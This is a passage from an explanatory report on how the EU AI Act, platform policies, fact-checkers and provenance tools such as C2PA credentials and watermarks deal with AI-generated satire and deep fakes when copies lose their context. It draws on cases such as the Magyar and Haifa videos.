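Another passage of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with the limit. The Act requires disclosure no later than a person's "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the first exposure of each person, not just of the first viewer. Read alone, that would oblige the maker to inform everyone who ever sees a copy. Elsewhere, the Commission narrows the duty by asking deployers in long distribution chains to take proportionate measures for the "targeted and foreseeable audience", such as contract terms that require a distributor to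 keep the label. Such terms can be enforced against a broadcaster under contract, but not against a stranger who downloads a copy.

### Evident to whom?

The audience matters again once a work is a deep fake, because the lighter disclosure applies only if the work's artistic, satirical or fictional nature is evident to the people exposed to it. A video can falsely appear authentic and still be evidently satirical, because viewers can recognise the satire without realising that AI was used. For example, they may believe that a politician really put on a clown costume for the cameras and still see that the sketch is mocking the politician. Similarly, viewers of a film with a digital replica of a dead actor know that the story is invented but may think the performance is real.

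The Commission gives three factors for deciding whether the nature of a work is evident:

- **Style:** the work may have the marks of its genre, such as irony or exaggeration in satire, or a recognisable artistic technique.
- **Context:** people may associate the platform, medium or place with satire, art or fiction.
- **Audience expectations:** people watching a film or playing a game expect invention.

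A copy keeps at least some of the original's style, because style consists of cues within the content. The context is lost, however, and expectations change with each new audience. Two of the three factors, context and expectations, therefore describe the original post and can be quite wrong for a copy that circulates without its context. Elon Musk's copy of the Harris parody, for instance, kept the exaggeration but lost the context.

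The Commission wants deployers to read the categories strictly, and it excludes work whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience". A deadpan spoof that readers are meant to believe for a moment is therefore hard to defend as evidently satirical. It is still lawful, but its label has to be as plain as the one on any other deep fake.

It is less clear how many confused viewers it takes to make a work ambiguous. Confusing one vulnerable part of the audience may be enough for content to count as a deep fake. If the same standard applied to "evidently", hardly any realistic satire on an open platform would qualify for the lighter regime, since some child or inattentive adult would always fail to recognise it as satire. The Commission does not seem to have intended this. Its example of satire is an AI-manipulated image of a real politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise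 in a humorous manner" that politician's policies, and it does not restrict where the image may appear. The guidelines do not repeat, for "evidently", the rule that deployers may disregard further dissemination by third parties, but the rule presumably applies there too, since it would be strange if the audience changed between two steps of the same assessment.

If a deep fake is both creative and informative, the informative character "should always prevail" and the deployer must use the standard label. This rule is easy to apply to a documentary that recreates a speech, but much harder to apply to satire, which often tells its audience something true about a policy in order to mock it. Read literally, the rule could exclude any sketch that includes real unemployment figures from the lighter regime. A narrower reading, under which the rule covers only works presented as sources of information,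 fits the politician example better, and a court might well prefer it.

The Commission's examples of content that does not count as evidently satirical or fictional mostly lack any sign of a joke or story. They include a teleshopping-style video in which synthetic people demonstrate a product, a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, and images that implicate celebrities in activities that never happened, with no fictional or satirical purpose. The Commission also lists realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on public social media. People who see these scenes in a feed could easily take them for archive footage, even though some might call them historical fiction.

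### Satire, fiction and everything else

The EU's list is broader than rules that protect only satire and parody. The Commission defines satirical works as those meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. Intention therefore matters here, although it is irrelevant to whether something is a deep fake. Fictional works are cultural works that put people or events in an imaginary but lifelike setting. Creative works must involve creative choices, and "analogous" works share the main features of the others without fitting neatly into one category.

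The dancing video of Susan Dell, which is hard to classify as satire, could therefore qualify as fictional or analogous. Its original post also had several signals, missing from the copy on X, that the video was fictional, so the deep fake was arguably evident fiction in the original post but not in the copy.

Spoof articles are outside the Act's definition of a deep fake, which covers only images, audio and video. The Act has a separate rule for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It requires disclosure unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, with no lighter requirement for satire. The Commission says fantasy novels fall outside this rule. It is less certain whether the rule covers a spoof news story about a minister, because text that communicates "opinions" on politics can count as informing the public,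 and satire usually expresses one.

A satirical site with an editor would naturally rely on the exception for human review. Under the guidelines, that review must at least include fact-checking the content, which is slightly absurd for satire. An editor who fact-checks a story about a six-year-old jailed for a book report will find that it is false. Presumably the editor only needs to verify the real events behind the joke, but the guidelines do not address this.

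### What the Code of Practice asks of satirists

The Act leaves satirists to choose the form of their label, and the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content offers one. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

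According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), signatories who publish satirical deep fakes promise to disclose them without hampering the work. They use an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI". People must be able to notice and understand it by the time they first see the work, without clicking on anything. Online, the label can sit beside the frame or in a part of the website or app that the signatory controls. For a cinema or exhibition, a notice on the ticket or in a leaflet can be enough.

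Under the Code, signatories normally embed the standard label for other deep fakes in the image or video itself, for instance in the top right corner, or show it as an overlay that looks to viewers like part of the picture. In videos they repeat it at intervals where possible, because people may see only a clip or a screenshot. The Code therefore accounts for copies of ordinary deep fakes that circulate without their original context, while letting satirists use a label that is lost when someone downloads the work. It encourages all signatories to work with platforms to keep the label on a work as it spreads, but this is voluntary.

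That choice avoids spoiling the joke, but it means that a work whose satire is judged evident to its first audience can carry a label that later audiences are unlikely to see. The Code doesn't prevent satirists who care about later viewers from voluntarily putting a small mark in the frame.

The label also shows only that AI was used. The EU's free icons combine "AI" with "generated" or "modified", and in user tests in several member states, versions with such words did better than designs without them. None of the icons mentions satire or fiction, so a viewer could still mistake a labelled fake speech for a re-enactment of a real one.

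In June, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) criticised the lack of detailed guidance on flexible disclosure for satire. The final guidelines, published a month later, added little. They leave deployers to judge what disclosure is "appropriate" in each case, considering the work's nature, audience and context. They are firmer about what is inadequate, such as a notice buried in the terms of use or under several menus. The invisible marks that providers must embed in AI output under Article 50(2) do not count as disclosure either, because viewers need a tool to detect them.

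### A satirical video leaves its subscribers

Suppose a satirical magazine publishes an AI-generated video on the subscriber-only part of its website. The video shows a real transport minister, who has just cut rail funding, solemnly opening a bus stop as the country's first high-speed line. A subscriber downloads the video and posts it on a public social network without a caption.

The company whose video model the magazine used is the provider, and it must ensure that the file carries a machine-readable mark. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

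The magazine is the deployer because it decided to use AI and for what purpose, and its staff animator has no separate duty. The magazine has to consider its subscribers and anyone else it can expect to see the page. If all of them know what the magazine does and expect invented footage, it can argue that the video is not a deep fake and needs no label. That argument is risky if the magazine sells family subscriptions, since children may think the ceremony is real. It is safer to accept that the video is a deep fake and rely on the lighter disclosure rules for evident satire. The exaggeration, the magazine's reputation and its readers' expectations all support treating it as evident satire, so an "AI" icon beside the video player should be enough.

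The subscriber who reposts the video has no duty under Article 50, because deployers are people who use an AI system under their authority and the subscriber has only passed on a file that someone else made. This is true even though the subscriber knows the video is a joke and the public cannot tell. A professional news page that reposted the video would not become a deployer either, but the Commission encourages such publishers to inform their viewers, and media law or professional codes may require them to.

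The exclusion for personal use would matter if the subscriber had made the video. The deployer rules don't cover individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include people who make deep fakes and share them on social media. A person who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally and must label the content. Garina understood the draft guidelines to mean that an individual's public deep fake on a matter of public interest might still need a disclosure. The final version lists social media deep fakes by private individuals as excluded, without that qualification. A private person's satire can therefore reach millions without a label, as long as the person doesn't regularly earn money from it.

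The magazine is not responsible for the repost, because it published to subscribers and did not have to plan for the general public. If it had also posted the video on its open social media page, its foreseeable audience would have included children and strangers. That would have weakened its claim that the satire was evident, and a label beside the player might no longer have been enough.

Social networks and other platforms that only host or transmit other people's content are not deployers, and the Commission merely "strongly" encourages them to preserve labels. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, those that the Commission has designated as very large must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. One way to reduce these risks, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to ensure that generated or manipulated media that falsely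 appear authentic are "distinguishable through prominent markings".

This provision fits the stripped copy better than Article 50(4). It covers fakes made with any tool, applies to the platform where the copy appears, and has no exception for satire or limit to the audience the maker could foresee. But it requires a platform to manage risk across its whole service, and marking fakes is one of several measures the platform may choose. A platform with a reasonable marking system could miss the minister's video without breaking the law.

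Even that duty does not apply on a small forum. The provider has marked the file invisibly and the magazine has labelled its own page, so both have complied. Neither the subscriber nor the forum has to add anything, and people who see the video there have no right under these rules to be told that AI made it. The minister could still use libel or privacy law, and the forum would have to deal with a notice that the video was illegal. Those remedies depend on harm or illegality and come after people have seen the video.

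### South Korea, India and Denmark

Other countries' rules range from no protection for satire to an exemption that names it. South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, makes AI businesses label synthetic media that people cannot easily distinguish from reality. As in the EU, artistic or creative works can carry the notice in a way that does not hinder their exhibition or enjoyment, but the labelling article doesn't name satire or require the work's nature to be evident. India's amended IT rules of February 2026 put labelling duties on platforms and on services that generate synthetic media. The duties cover content that seems real and is likely to pass for an actual person or event, with exceptions for routine editing, accessibility and some educational material, but none for satire. The copyright bill that Denmark's government put out for consultation in July 2025 gave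 people a right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of them without consent. It exempted caricature, satire, parody and pastiche, except where they were misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or essential interests.

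## How do platforms, fact-checkers and users decide that a post is a joke?

EU law lets large platforms choose how they mark realistic fakes, so what viewers learn about a copy depends mostly on the platforms' own rules. YouTube and TikTok mainly consider whether a post looks real. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also considers how badly the post might mislead the public. X's parody rules concern the posting account. Fact-checkers and users can add what a platform missed, but they usually deal with one post at a time.

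### What the platforms' own rules test

Meta's *Misinformation* policy has two rules on synthetic media, and neither exempts satire. Users must declare photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered. Meta may also add its own notice when such media deal with an important public issue and carry a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public". The policy mentions satire only in its introduction, as one of the harmless ways people write untrue things, with the example "My husband just won Husband of the Year."

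The duty to declare falls on whoever posts the video, so unlike the EU's AI Act, it covers someone who downloads a parody and uploads it again. But people who strip a video of its context are the least likely to comply, since some want to deceive and others think the video is real.

Meta's own pages do not describe its labels in detail. The fullest public account is *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta set up to review how it moderates content. Meta automatically applies the plain label, "AI Info", to still images in which it detects the metadata that many image generators add. A video gets this label only if the user discloses the use of AI or Meta's policy staff apply it. Only policy staff apply the stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", and only after someone has escalated the post to them. None of the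 labels reduces a post's reach, though people who reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up.

YouTube's disclosure rule depends on whether AI content looks real. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. They need not disclose "someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world" or an AI-made missile in a fully animated video. The unicorn example first appeared in YouTube's 2024 announcement of the rule, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, which used the phrase "clearly unrealistic content".

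This duty applies whether or not the creator is joking. YouTube's examples of what creators must disclose include a public figure stealing something they did not steal, so the invented video of a mayor selling the library for a suitcase of cash would need a label, even with the singing. The fake video of President Trump in a cave with blond giants is harder to classify. It makes a real person appear to do something he did not, but the scene is not much more plausible than the unicorn.

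Since May 2026 YouTube has also labelled videos automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), the label appears directly below the player, or over the picture in Shorts, the site's short videos. For unrealistic or animated content, the notice appears only in the expanded description. Automatic detection can restore a label to a copy that has lost it, even if the uploader declares nothing. The uploader can usually remove the label by answering "No" to a question about AI use. The exceptions are videos made with YouTube's own tools, videos that a moderator has labelled, and files carrying provenance data in the C2PA format, an open standard for recording how a file was made.

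TikTok requires creators to label AI content with "realistic-appearing scenes or people" (*Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*). In its April guidelines, TikTok (2024) defined this as content that "would lead someone to believe" that the person is real or the event took place. Read literally, this definition would cover content that fooled one credulous viewer, a far lower bar than a court's reasonable reader. But TikTok's example, a scene in the style or quality of a photograph, suggests that moderators look mainly at the picture. The wording has since changed, and according to an automated analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the 2026 text does not define "realistically depict", which leaves the threshold to the platform.

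TikTok told Fortune (2024) that its rule does not cover cartoon-style AI content unless the content breaks another policy, such as the one on impersonation. YouTube treats animation similarly. These exemptions assume that viewers cannot be misled by a picture they can see is drawn. But the AI image of Susan Dell in the style of *South Park* misled people about who had drawn it, and it was not realistic enough to trigger a label on either platform.

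X's parody rules apply to accounts. Its help pages require accounts that depict another person or organisation to carry a parody, commentary or fan label, use a different profile picture from their subject's, and put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the beginning of the account name and in the profile description. X introduced the label in January 2025, at first as an option, so that people "are not confused by your account", as quoted in The Hill. The requirement to put the word at the beginning of the name took effect on 10 April 2025, according to Social Media Today.

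The start of the account name is a good place for a cue because X shows the name above every post and a screenshot usually includes it, though a downloaded video does not. X's parody label requirements also apply only to accounts that pose as somebody else, so an account that posts fake speeches by politicians under its own name does not need a label.

In 2023 and 2024, X had a separate policy on manipulated media in posts. It allowed memes and satire unless they caused significant confusion about whether the media were authentic, so a joke could lose this exemption if enough viewers thought it was real. Elon Musk shared the Harris parody while that policy was in force.

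TikTok also bars users from pretending to be someone else unless they identify the account as a fan or parody account in the display name, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) to the state's attorney general. Under the same guidelines, TikTok does not recommend reused clips posted without creative edits, "such as clips that show someone else's watermark or logo". This provision is meant to discourage unoriginal content, but it could make copies harder to trace because it gives reposters a reason to crop out the maker's name, which is sometimes the last sign of where a joke came from.

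### The Péter Magyar video

On 4 November 2025 the administrator of a Facebook page about Hungarian politics posted an eight-second video in which Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, complains with exaggerated frustration about robocalls, the automated calls that parties use in campaigns. In the caption, the administrator recalled that Magyar had walked out of a television interview in 2024 and joked that the video showed why he had been "raging". Magyar's facial expressions and manner of speaking suggested that the video was AI-generated.

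The post drew more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, more than 1,400 of them laughing faces. By 24 November, 209 users had reported it for hateful conduct, fraud or unspecified violations. That day Meta sent one of the reports for review, and an automated system decided that the post broke no rules. No fact-checker rated the post. The user who filed that report appealed, and on 23 April 2026 the Oversight Board announced that it would take the case (*Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026). By then Magyar's party, Tisza, had won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament.

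Meta told the Board that it had no reason to remove the video because the video did not appear to interfere with political processes. Meta also said the video would not have merited a label if policy staff had seen it in November. Its reasons were that the video had appeared "well in advance of a critical event", such as the April election, and "seems intended for comedic effect", which made it unlikely to create a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. In its public statement, *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta gave only the comic effect as its reason for not labelling the video.

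The Board had invited comments on how satire relates to misinformation and seemed ready to examine Meta's reasoning. A panel had begun to deliberate when the user who posted the video deleted it. That left nothing to restore or review, so the Board closed the case on 12 May 2026 without deciding whether a post's comic purpose should count as a reason not to label it. It plans to consider the public comments in later cases.

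These reactions, like views and likes, are weak evidence of what viewers believed, since someone who thought Magyar had really lost his temper might laugh too. The 209 reports don't establish that viewers were confused either, since a supporter of Magyar could report the video as hateful while knowing it was fake.

### Should a joke carry a label anyway?

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of fact-checking organisations, thought that Meta should have labelled the video. In its comment to the Board, EFCSN (2026) corrected the account of what the joke was about. Its Hungarian member, Lakmusz, had found the video and recognised a reference to that month's leak from Tisza's mobile app, which exposed the personal data of 200,000 activists and supporters. The leak was one of the main news stories of the day, and this weakens Meta's argument about timing, because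 a joke about a major political story concerns the public whether or not an election is near.

Lakmusz also identified the video's poster as István Szakács, a public figure associated with Megafon, a network of influencers who promote Fidesz, the rival party to Magyar's. His affiliation doesn't make the video less of a joke, since satirists usually take sides. But EFCSN pointed out that mocking politicians is one of the most effective ways to campaign, and concluded that comic intent should not count when a viewer could reasonably take the content for a real event. It wanted a label wherever there is a reasonable risk of materially deceiving a significant part of the public, taking into account that people on Facebook glance at posts and scroll on.

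"Labelling AI-generated satire doesn't defuse the joke," the network wrote. Judge Mendez in California had written that a compulsory disclaimer would kill it, but they had different labels in mind. California wanted text that would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video, whereas Meta attaches a notice of a few words to the post. The First Amendment doesn't prevent Meta from doing this, because it restrains governments, not companies. A label would still take something away from a deadpan spoof, but the Magyar video was far from deadpan, with wild gestures and a voice that does not sound like his.

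The network's case is weakest on technology. It argued that platforms could label AI content on a large scale at almost no extra cost, but it also wrote that it knew of no tool that reliably detects and labels such content. If platforms had to label widely with poor detection tools, they would label some real footage as AI, and false accusations of fakery are already common. In about a third of the suspected deepfake cases analysed by a team at the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026), somebody had wrongly called authentic media AI-generated.

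Meta could also reply that a strong warning means more if it is rare, which is a fair reason to limit "High Risk" labels but not to leave the video unlabelled. EFCSN describes the video as photorealistic, so Meta's own policy apparently required the poster to declare it, even as a joke, and a declaration would have produced the plain "AI Info" label. The reasons Meta gave the Board concern only the labels that the company adds itself. Enforcing the poster's duty to declare the video would have given the fact-checkers much of what they wanted.

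A caption is a poor place to disclose the use of AI. During the Hungarian campaign, fact-checkers saw many posts whose makers disclosed it at the very end of the caption, where readers had to press "see more" to find it.

WITNESS argues that labelling individual posts is not enough, because clearly labelled or obviously synthetic content can still reinforce a story through repetition. The Hungarian campaign mixed deception with caricature, including animated vegetables that endorsed political messages. Viewers know the vegetables are fictional, so deciding what is obviously fictional does little to address influence through repetition.

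### The Haifa video and copies from other platforms

A fake video of Haifa shows what happens when a platform relies on people to declare their own fakes, although it was not a joke. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, overlaid with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page had 161,000 followers and its user was in the Philippines. The post drew more than 700,000 views. Several commenters noticed that the video was AI-generated, and unrealistic white birds fly through it.

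Six users reported the post, but Meta's systems sent none of the reports to a human reviewer. An automated classifier sent the video to fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it because Meta flags more material than they can handle. When the Board took the case that November, Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defended leaving the post up. Policy staff looked at the post only after that, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

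On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. The Board found that labelling could not depend so heavily on self-disclosure, since a page posing as a news source will not disclose its own deception. The same weakness affects satire, because a video gets a label when the satirist discloses the use of AI but not when a stranger reposts it as news, so viewers of the misleading repost get less warning.

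The video appears to have started on TikTok and then spread to Facebook, Instagram and X. The news agency AFP had already checked a version that was almost certainly the same clip, but Meta applies a fact-check only to identical and near-identical posts, and the text added to this one may have made it too different to qualify. Weeks later, the Board's researchers found several versions and related screenshots on Meta's platforms, none with a label. The Board wanted Meta to extend fact-check ratings to a broader category of very similar videos.

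The Board also made seven recommendations, including better detection of AI in video and audio and a separate set of rules for AI content. Some members thought that labels were not enough without reduced distribution. Meta responded on 8 May. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, reports that Meta declined to write the separate rules and was still assessing whether it could apply the "High Risk" labels more often. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

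### How fact-checkers rate satire

Fact-checkers decide both whether a joke needs checking and what to call it, and Lead Stories considers a different audience for each decision. Its *Satire Policy* reserves the word "satire" for untrue stories that are funny, that criticise or mock people or ideas, and that a reasonable person can tell are jokes. But when deciding whether to check a story, its staff look at actual readers, and may write about it if several commenters seem to take it at face value. The policy's list of people who might miss a joke includes children, drunk people and foreign journalists who have never heard of The Onion.

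A story can therefore be obviously satirical by one test and still warrant a fact-check by the other. In autumn 2026 Lead Stories fact-checked a mock security alert about a flaw called "HTML2Shell", which it described as programmer humour. The alert's serial number ended in 42069, which combines two numbers that people online treat as jokes. Programmers would recognise this as a sign that the alert was a joke, but most other people would not.

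Lead Stories requires signs of fiction to be visible without scrolling or clicking, and treats a disclaimer hidden in a footer or a tiny font as a possible sign of deception. The reasonable person in its policy reads less than the one in English libel law, who reads to the end of the article. Satire doesn't always need a disclaimer, but a funny story presented as offbeat news does. Publishers who object to a "False" rating can make their notices clearer and ask for a new rating.

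When another site copies a satirical article and presents it as real, Lead Stories rates the copy separately and labels it "False". The separate label matters more to publishers than to readers. Facebook reduces the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rate false, and pages that repeatedly share them can lose reach and advertising income, but most of these penalties do not apply to satire. The penalties therefore fall on the person who removed the context rather than on the satirist. This no longer applies in the United States, where Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme with notes written by users.

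Some fact-checkers also publish their ratings using MediaReview, a set of standard tags that search engines and platforms can read and that is part of the shared web vocabulary Schema.org. The tag *SatireOrParodyContent* applies to a video that somebody made as political or humorous commentary and presents in that context. A reshare without the relevant context is "more likely" to be rated "missing context". The same video can therefore correctly have two ratings, depending on the post.

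The "missing context" rating fits synthetic satire badly. The entry *DecontextualizedContent* defines it as presenting *unaltered* media inaccurately, for instance with the wrong date or place, but a fake speech isn't a recording of a real event. A fact-checker could treat the satirist's video as the original, which the reposter has left unaltered, but viewers would probably understand the rating differently. Someone who sees "missing context" on an AI-made video of Kamala Harris might conclude that she did say those words somewhere else. For realistic satire, a fact-checker would do better to write that AI made the video and that it began as a joke than to apply a single tag.

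### Community Notes

On X, users can attach corrections to posts through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor marks a post as misleading or not misleading, chooses reasons from a list and writes a short note. A contributor can mark a post as misleading because it is a joke "that might be misinterpreted as a fact", or as not misleading because it is clearly satire.

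Pröllochs (2022), in *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter’s Birdwatch Platform*, analysed the 11,802 Birdwatch notes written up to the end of July 2021. Nine in ten called a post misleading, and satire made up 3% of the reasons given in those notes. It made up 12% of the reasons in notes that called a post not misleading. Since there were far fewer of these notes, contributors probably warned about jokes that could be mistaken for fact more often than they identified posts as obvious jokes. The figures come from a pilot in which only participants saw notes on the posts themselves, and they reflect contributors' opinions of posts, not whether anyone had misread them.

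Both options can apply to the same post, since it can be clearly satire to the contributor and still fool somebody else. Contributors argue about this in the notes themselves, where "NNN" is shorthand for "no note needed". In December 2023, one contributor replied to others who thought something "obviously a joke" needed no note, writing that knowing this "doesn't mean everyone else who uses this platform does". The contributor filed this reply, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), as "not misleading", so a count by category would group it with the notes it disputed.

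In a November 2024 note kept by Birdwatch Archive (2024), another contributor called the understanding of satire "very subjective" and argued for adding context because the "Bio of the account does not appear when post pops on different tl [timeline]". This makes the profile description a poor place for a disclaimer. The account's followers may have read it once, but strangers who come across the post in their feeds see only the name and the post. X's later rule, which puts the word "parody" at the start of the name, solves this problem for accounts that impersonate someone, but satire from other accounts still depends on the post itself to show that it is a joke.

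X publishes a Community Note only when contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* counts 2,181,993 notes, written by users and specialised AI bots, of which 10.9% are visible on X. The requirement protects satirists from hostile campaigns, since their targets' supporters cannot get a note published by themselves. But it may also keep useful notes off political jokes, because one side is likely to find the joke obvious and the other to find it deceptive. Pröllochs found less agreement about notes on posts from accounts with many followers.

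### What each can see, and whether it reaches the copies

| Who decides | What they can see | When they act | Whether the decision reaches copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person posting | How they made the work, or only the copy they found | At upload | No, each new poster has to declare it again |
| Automatic detection | The file and its metadata, but not the joke | Without waiting for a report | Yes, if the signals survive |
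| Meta's policy staff | The post, its caption and the page behind it | After somebody escalates it | Not in the Haifa case |
| Oversight Board | All of that, and Meta's answers to its questions | Nearly nine months after the Haifa post | Meta considers identical posts in a parallel context |
| Fact-checkers | Several copies, the source and the comments | From a day to several months | On Meta's platforms, only near-identical posts |
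| Community Notes contributors | The post and whatever they know about it | When people who usually disagree agree | Sometimes, for notes about a picture or video |

Detection software is quick but cannot distinguish a spoof from a hoax, because both may come from the same video model. Fact-checkers are best placed to recognise that a copy began as satire, since they look for the first post. They found the original video of the dancing Susan Dell within a day of the copy appearing on X. But they can check only a few of the many posts in circulation, and may never check a joke that spreads slowly. In the Haifa case, commenters were quick and accurate, but their remarks appeared only under that one post.

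Matching software can apply some decisions about one copy to other copies. TikTok uses it to find identical or highly similar versions of content that breaks its rules. X lets contributors write a note about an image or video itself, and the note then appears on other posts with matching media. Meta's commitment to the Oversight Board is narrower, because the Board's charter refers to identical content "with parallel context", and a satirical video without its caption is in a different context.

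The Board's call for wider matching suits the Haifa video, which was deceptive wherever it appeared, but wide matching can mislabel satire. If a fact-checker rates a copy without its caption "False" and the software extends that rating to every matching file, the satirist's captioned original will also be rated "False" and may be shown to fewer people. If the first rating is "Satire", the same process would apply it to copies posted as news, excusing the people who posted them. An "AI-generated" label can safely go on every copy because it is true of all of them. Whether a post is a joke has to be decided for each post, and so far that takes a person who can see both the copy and its source.

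## Do provenance labels survive resharing, and do they help?

A platform can put an "AI-generated" label on every copy of a work only if its software recognises each copy. Captions and account names are lost when someone downloads a file, so companies have built signals that are attached to the file or embedded in the picture. Some of these signals survive a good deal of copying, but platforms often don't show viewers a label. A viewer who does see one learns that AI made the video but not that it is a joke.

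### How the four kinds of signal work

Content Credentials are signed provenance data that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone makes a video with a tool that supports the standard, the tool writes statements about the file, such as which company's model made it and when. It then computes a hash of each statement and of the video, and signs the hashes with a secret key. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Software that later opens the file recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has tampered with the video or the statements. The specification leaves the choice of trusted signers to a separate list, according to the technical reference site imgkey.

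Content Credentials are hard to forge, but they can easily be lost. Compressing a video changes its bytes, so the hash stored in its credentials no longer matches, even if the credentials stay attached. Anyone can also delete the credentials without changing the picture.

An imperceptible watermark is part of the content. The AI model, or a program that runs after it, makes tiny changes to the brightness of pixels, the sound or the choice of words, in a pattern that a detector can find. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to its images alongside Content Credentials, and in July it extended the watermark to audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that credentials hold more information, while the watermark is more likely to last. Each kind of watermark needs its own detector, so a viewer who doesn't know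 which company made a video doesn't know which detector to use.

A visible watermark is a word or logo in the picture. It needs no software, and anyone can crop it out.

Fingerprint matching leaves the file unchanged. A service computes and stores a compact description of how a video looks or sounds, then compares new uploads with its stored descriptions. Unlike a hash, this description changes only slightly when somebody compresses or resizes the video, so the service can recognise near-copies, but only of videos it has already fingerprinted.

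Researchers also use "fingerprint" to mean the accidental traces that a particular model leaves in its output. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for detecting these traces, such as spotting the patterns of a speech generator. These methods infer that AI made a file from how it looks or sounds, whereas fingerprint matching recognises a known work.

The C2PA standard can combine these signals. It calls the exact hash a "hard binding" and a watermark or fingerprint a "soft binding". If a copy has lost its credentials, software can use the soft binding to find the stored credentials and display them.

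### One video, copied five times

Suppose a satirist makes an AI video of a real finance minister holding a state funeral for a coin. The file has Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. The satirist also puts "AI satire" in the bottom corner and registers a fingerprint with a matching service. Other people then copy the video in the usual ways.

| What happens to the video | Signed credentials | Invisible watermark | Words in the corner | Fingerprint match |
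|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads the file to a platform | Many platforms remove them | Should remain | Remain | Should work |
| The platform compresses it | No longer match the file, unless the platform signs it again | Should remain, though heavy compression weakens it | Remain, perhaps blurred | Should work |
| Someone crops it for a phone screen | Lost, unless the editing tool supports the standard | May remain | Often lost | Less reliable as more of the picture goes |
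| Someone records the screen | Lost, because the recording is a new file | May remain | Remain | Should work |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | May remain, if every frame carries it | Remain | Works if the service compares single frames |

The credentials column is the most certain, because OpenAI itself says that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can destroy credentials. The watermark column is less certain, because OpenAI says only that watermarks are more durable and gives no survival rates.

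A real case suggests that watermarks can survive resharing. Lead Stories detected a watermark in each of the three AI images from President Trump's post about the Mullin family, although the images had passed through at least two earlier copies.

Credentials can survive cropping if the editing software supports the C2PA standard. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper's picture desk crops a photograph in such software, which writes new credentials that record the crop and point to the original photograph as the parent of the edited one. The free app that a stranger uses to trim a funny video may not do this.

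People who set out to remove a watermark often can. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites studies in which attackers erased up to 99% of the signal, for instance by having another model regenerate the content. It also cites studies in which watermarks were forged, making human work look synthetic. Such tampering matters less for satire than for fraud, since most people who pass on a spoof without its caption, for example as a screenshot, are careless or in a hurry rather than trying to remove a watermark. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a tool that adds no marks.

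### What the EU Code asks of model makers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their output so that machines can detect it, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how. The Code accepts that no single technique is good enough yet for most content, so companies that sign it promise at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Ordinary text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and do not meet the requirement by themselves.

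The Code's passage on signed metadata does not mention C2PA, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the description.

Signatories also promise that their marking and detection will withstand ordinary handling, "to the extent technically feasible". The list of ordinary handling covers nearly everything that happens to the minister's funeral video, including compression, cropping, mirroring, screenshots and screen recording. It also includes filming a screen with a camera. The promise applies to the layers together, so the watermark can make up for the fragile metadata.

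Signatories to the Code must also try to keep any metadata already in a file that a user gives their system, and must forbid users to strip it. They must offer a free detector, normally open to the public if the public may see the content. At present a fact-checker has to upload a suspicious file to one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable marker in the file that shows which detector to use.

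In August 2026 the investigative news site Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

The obligations are lighter where copies circulate. Signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. Providers of free, open-source models need only say in their documentation that users should not remove the metadata, which anyone running the model can ignore.

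### How often do platforms show a label?

In the first of its two audits, published in October 2025, Indicator spent three weeks posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 169 of the 516 posts, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

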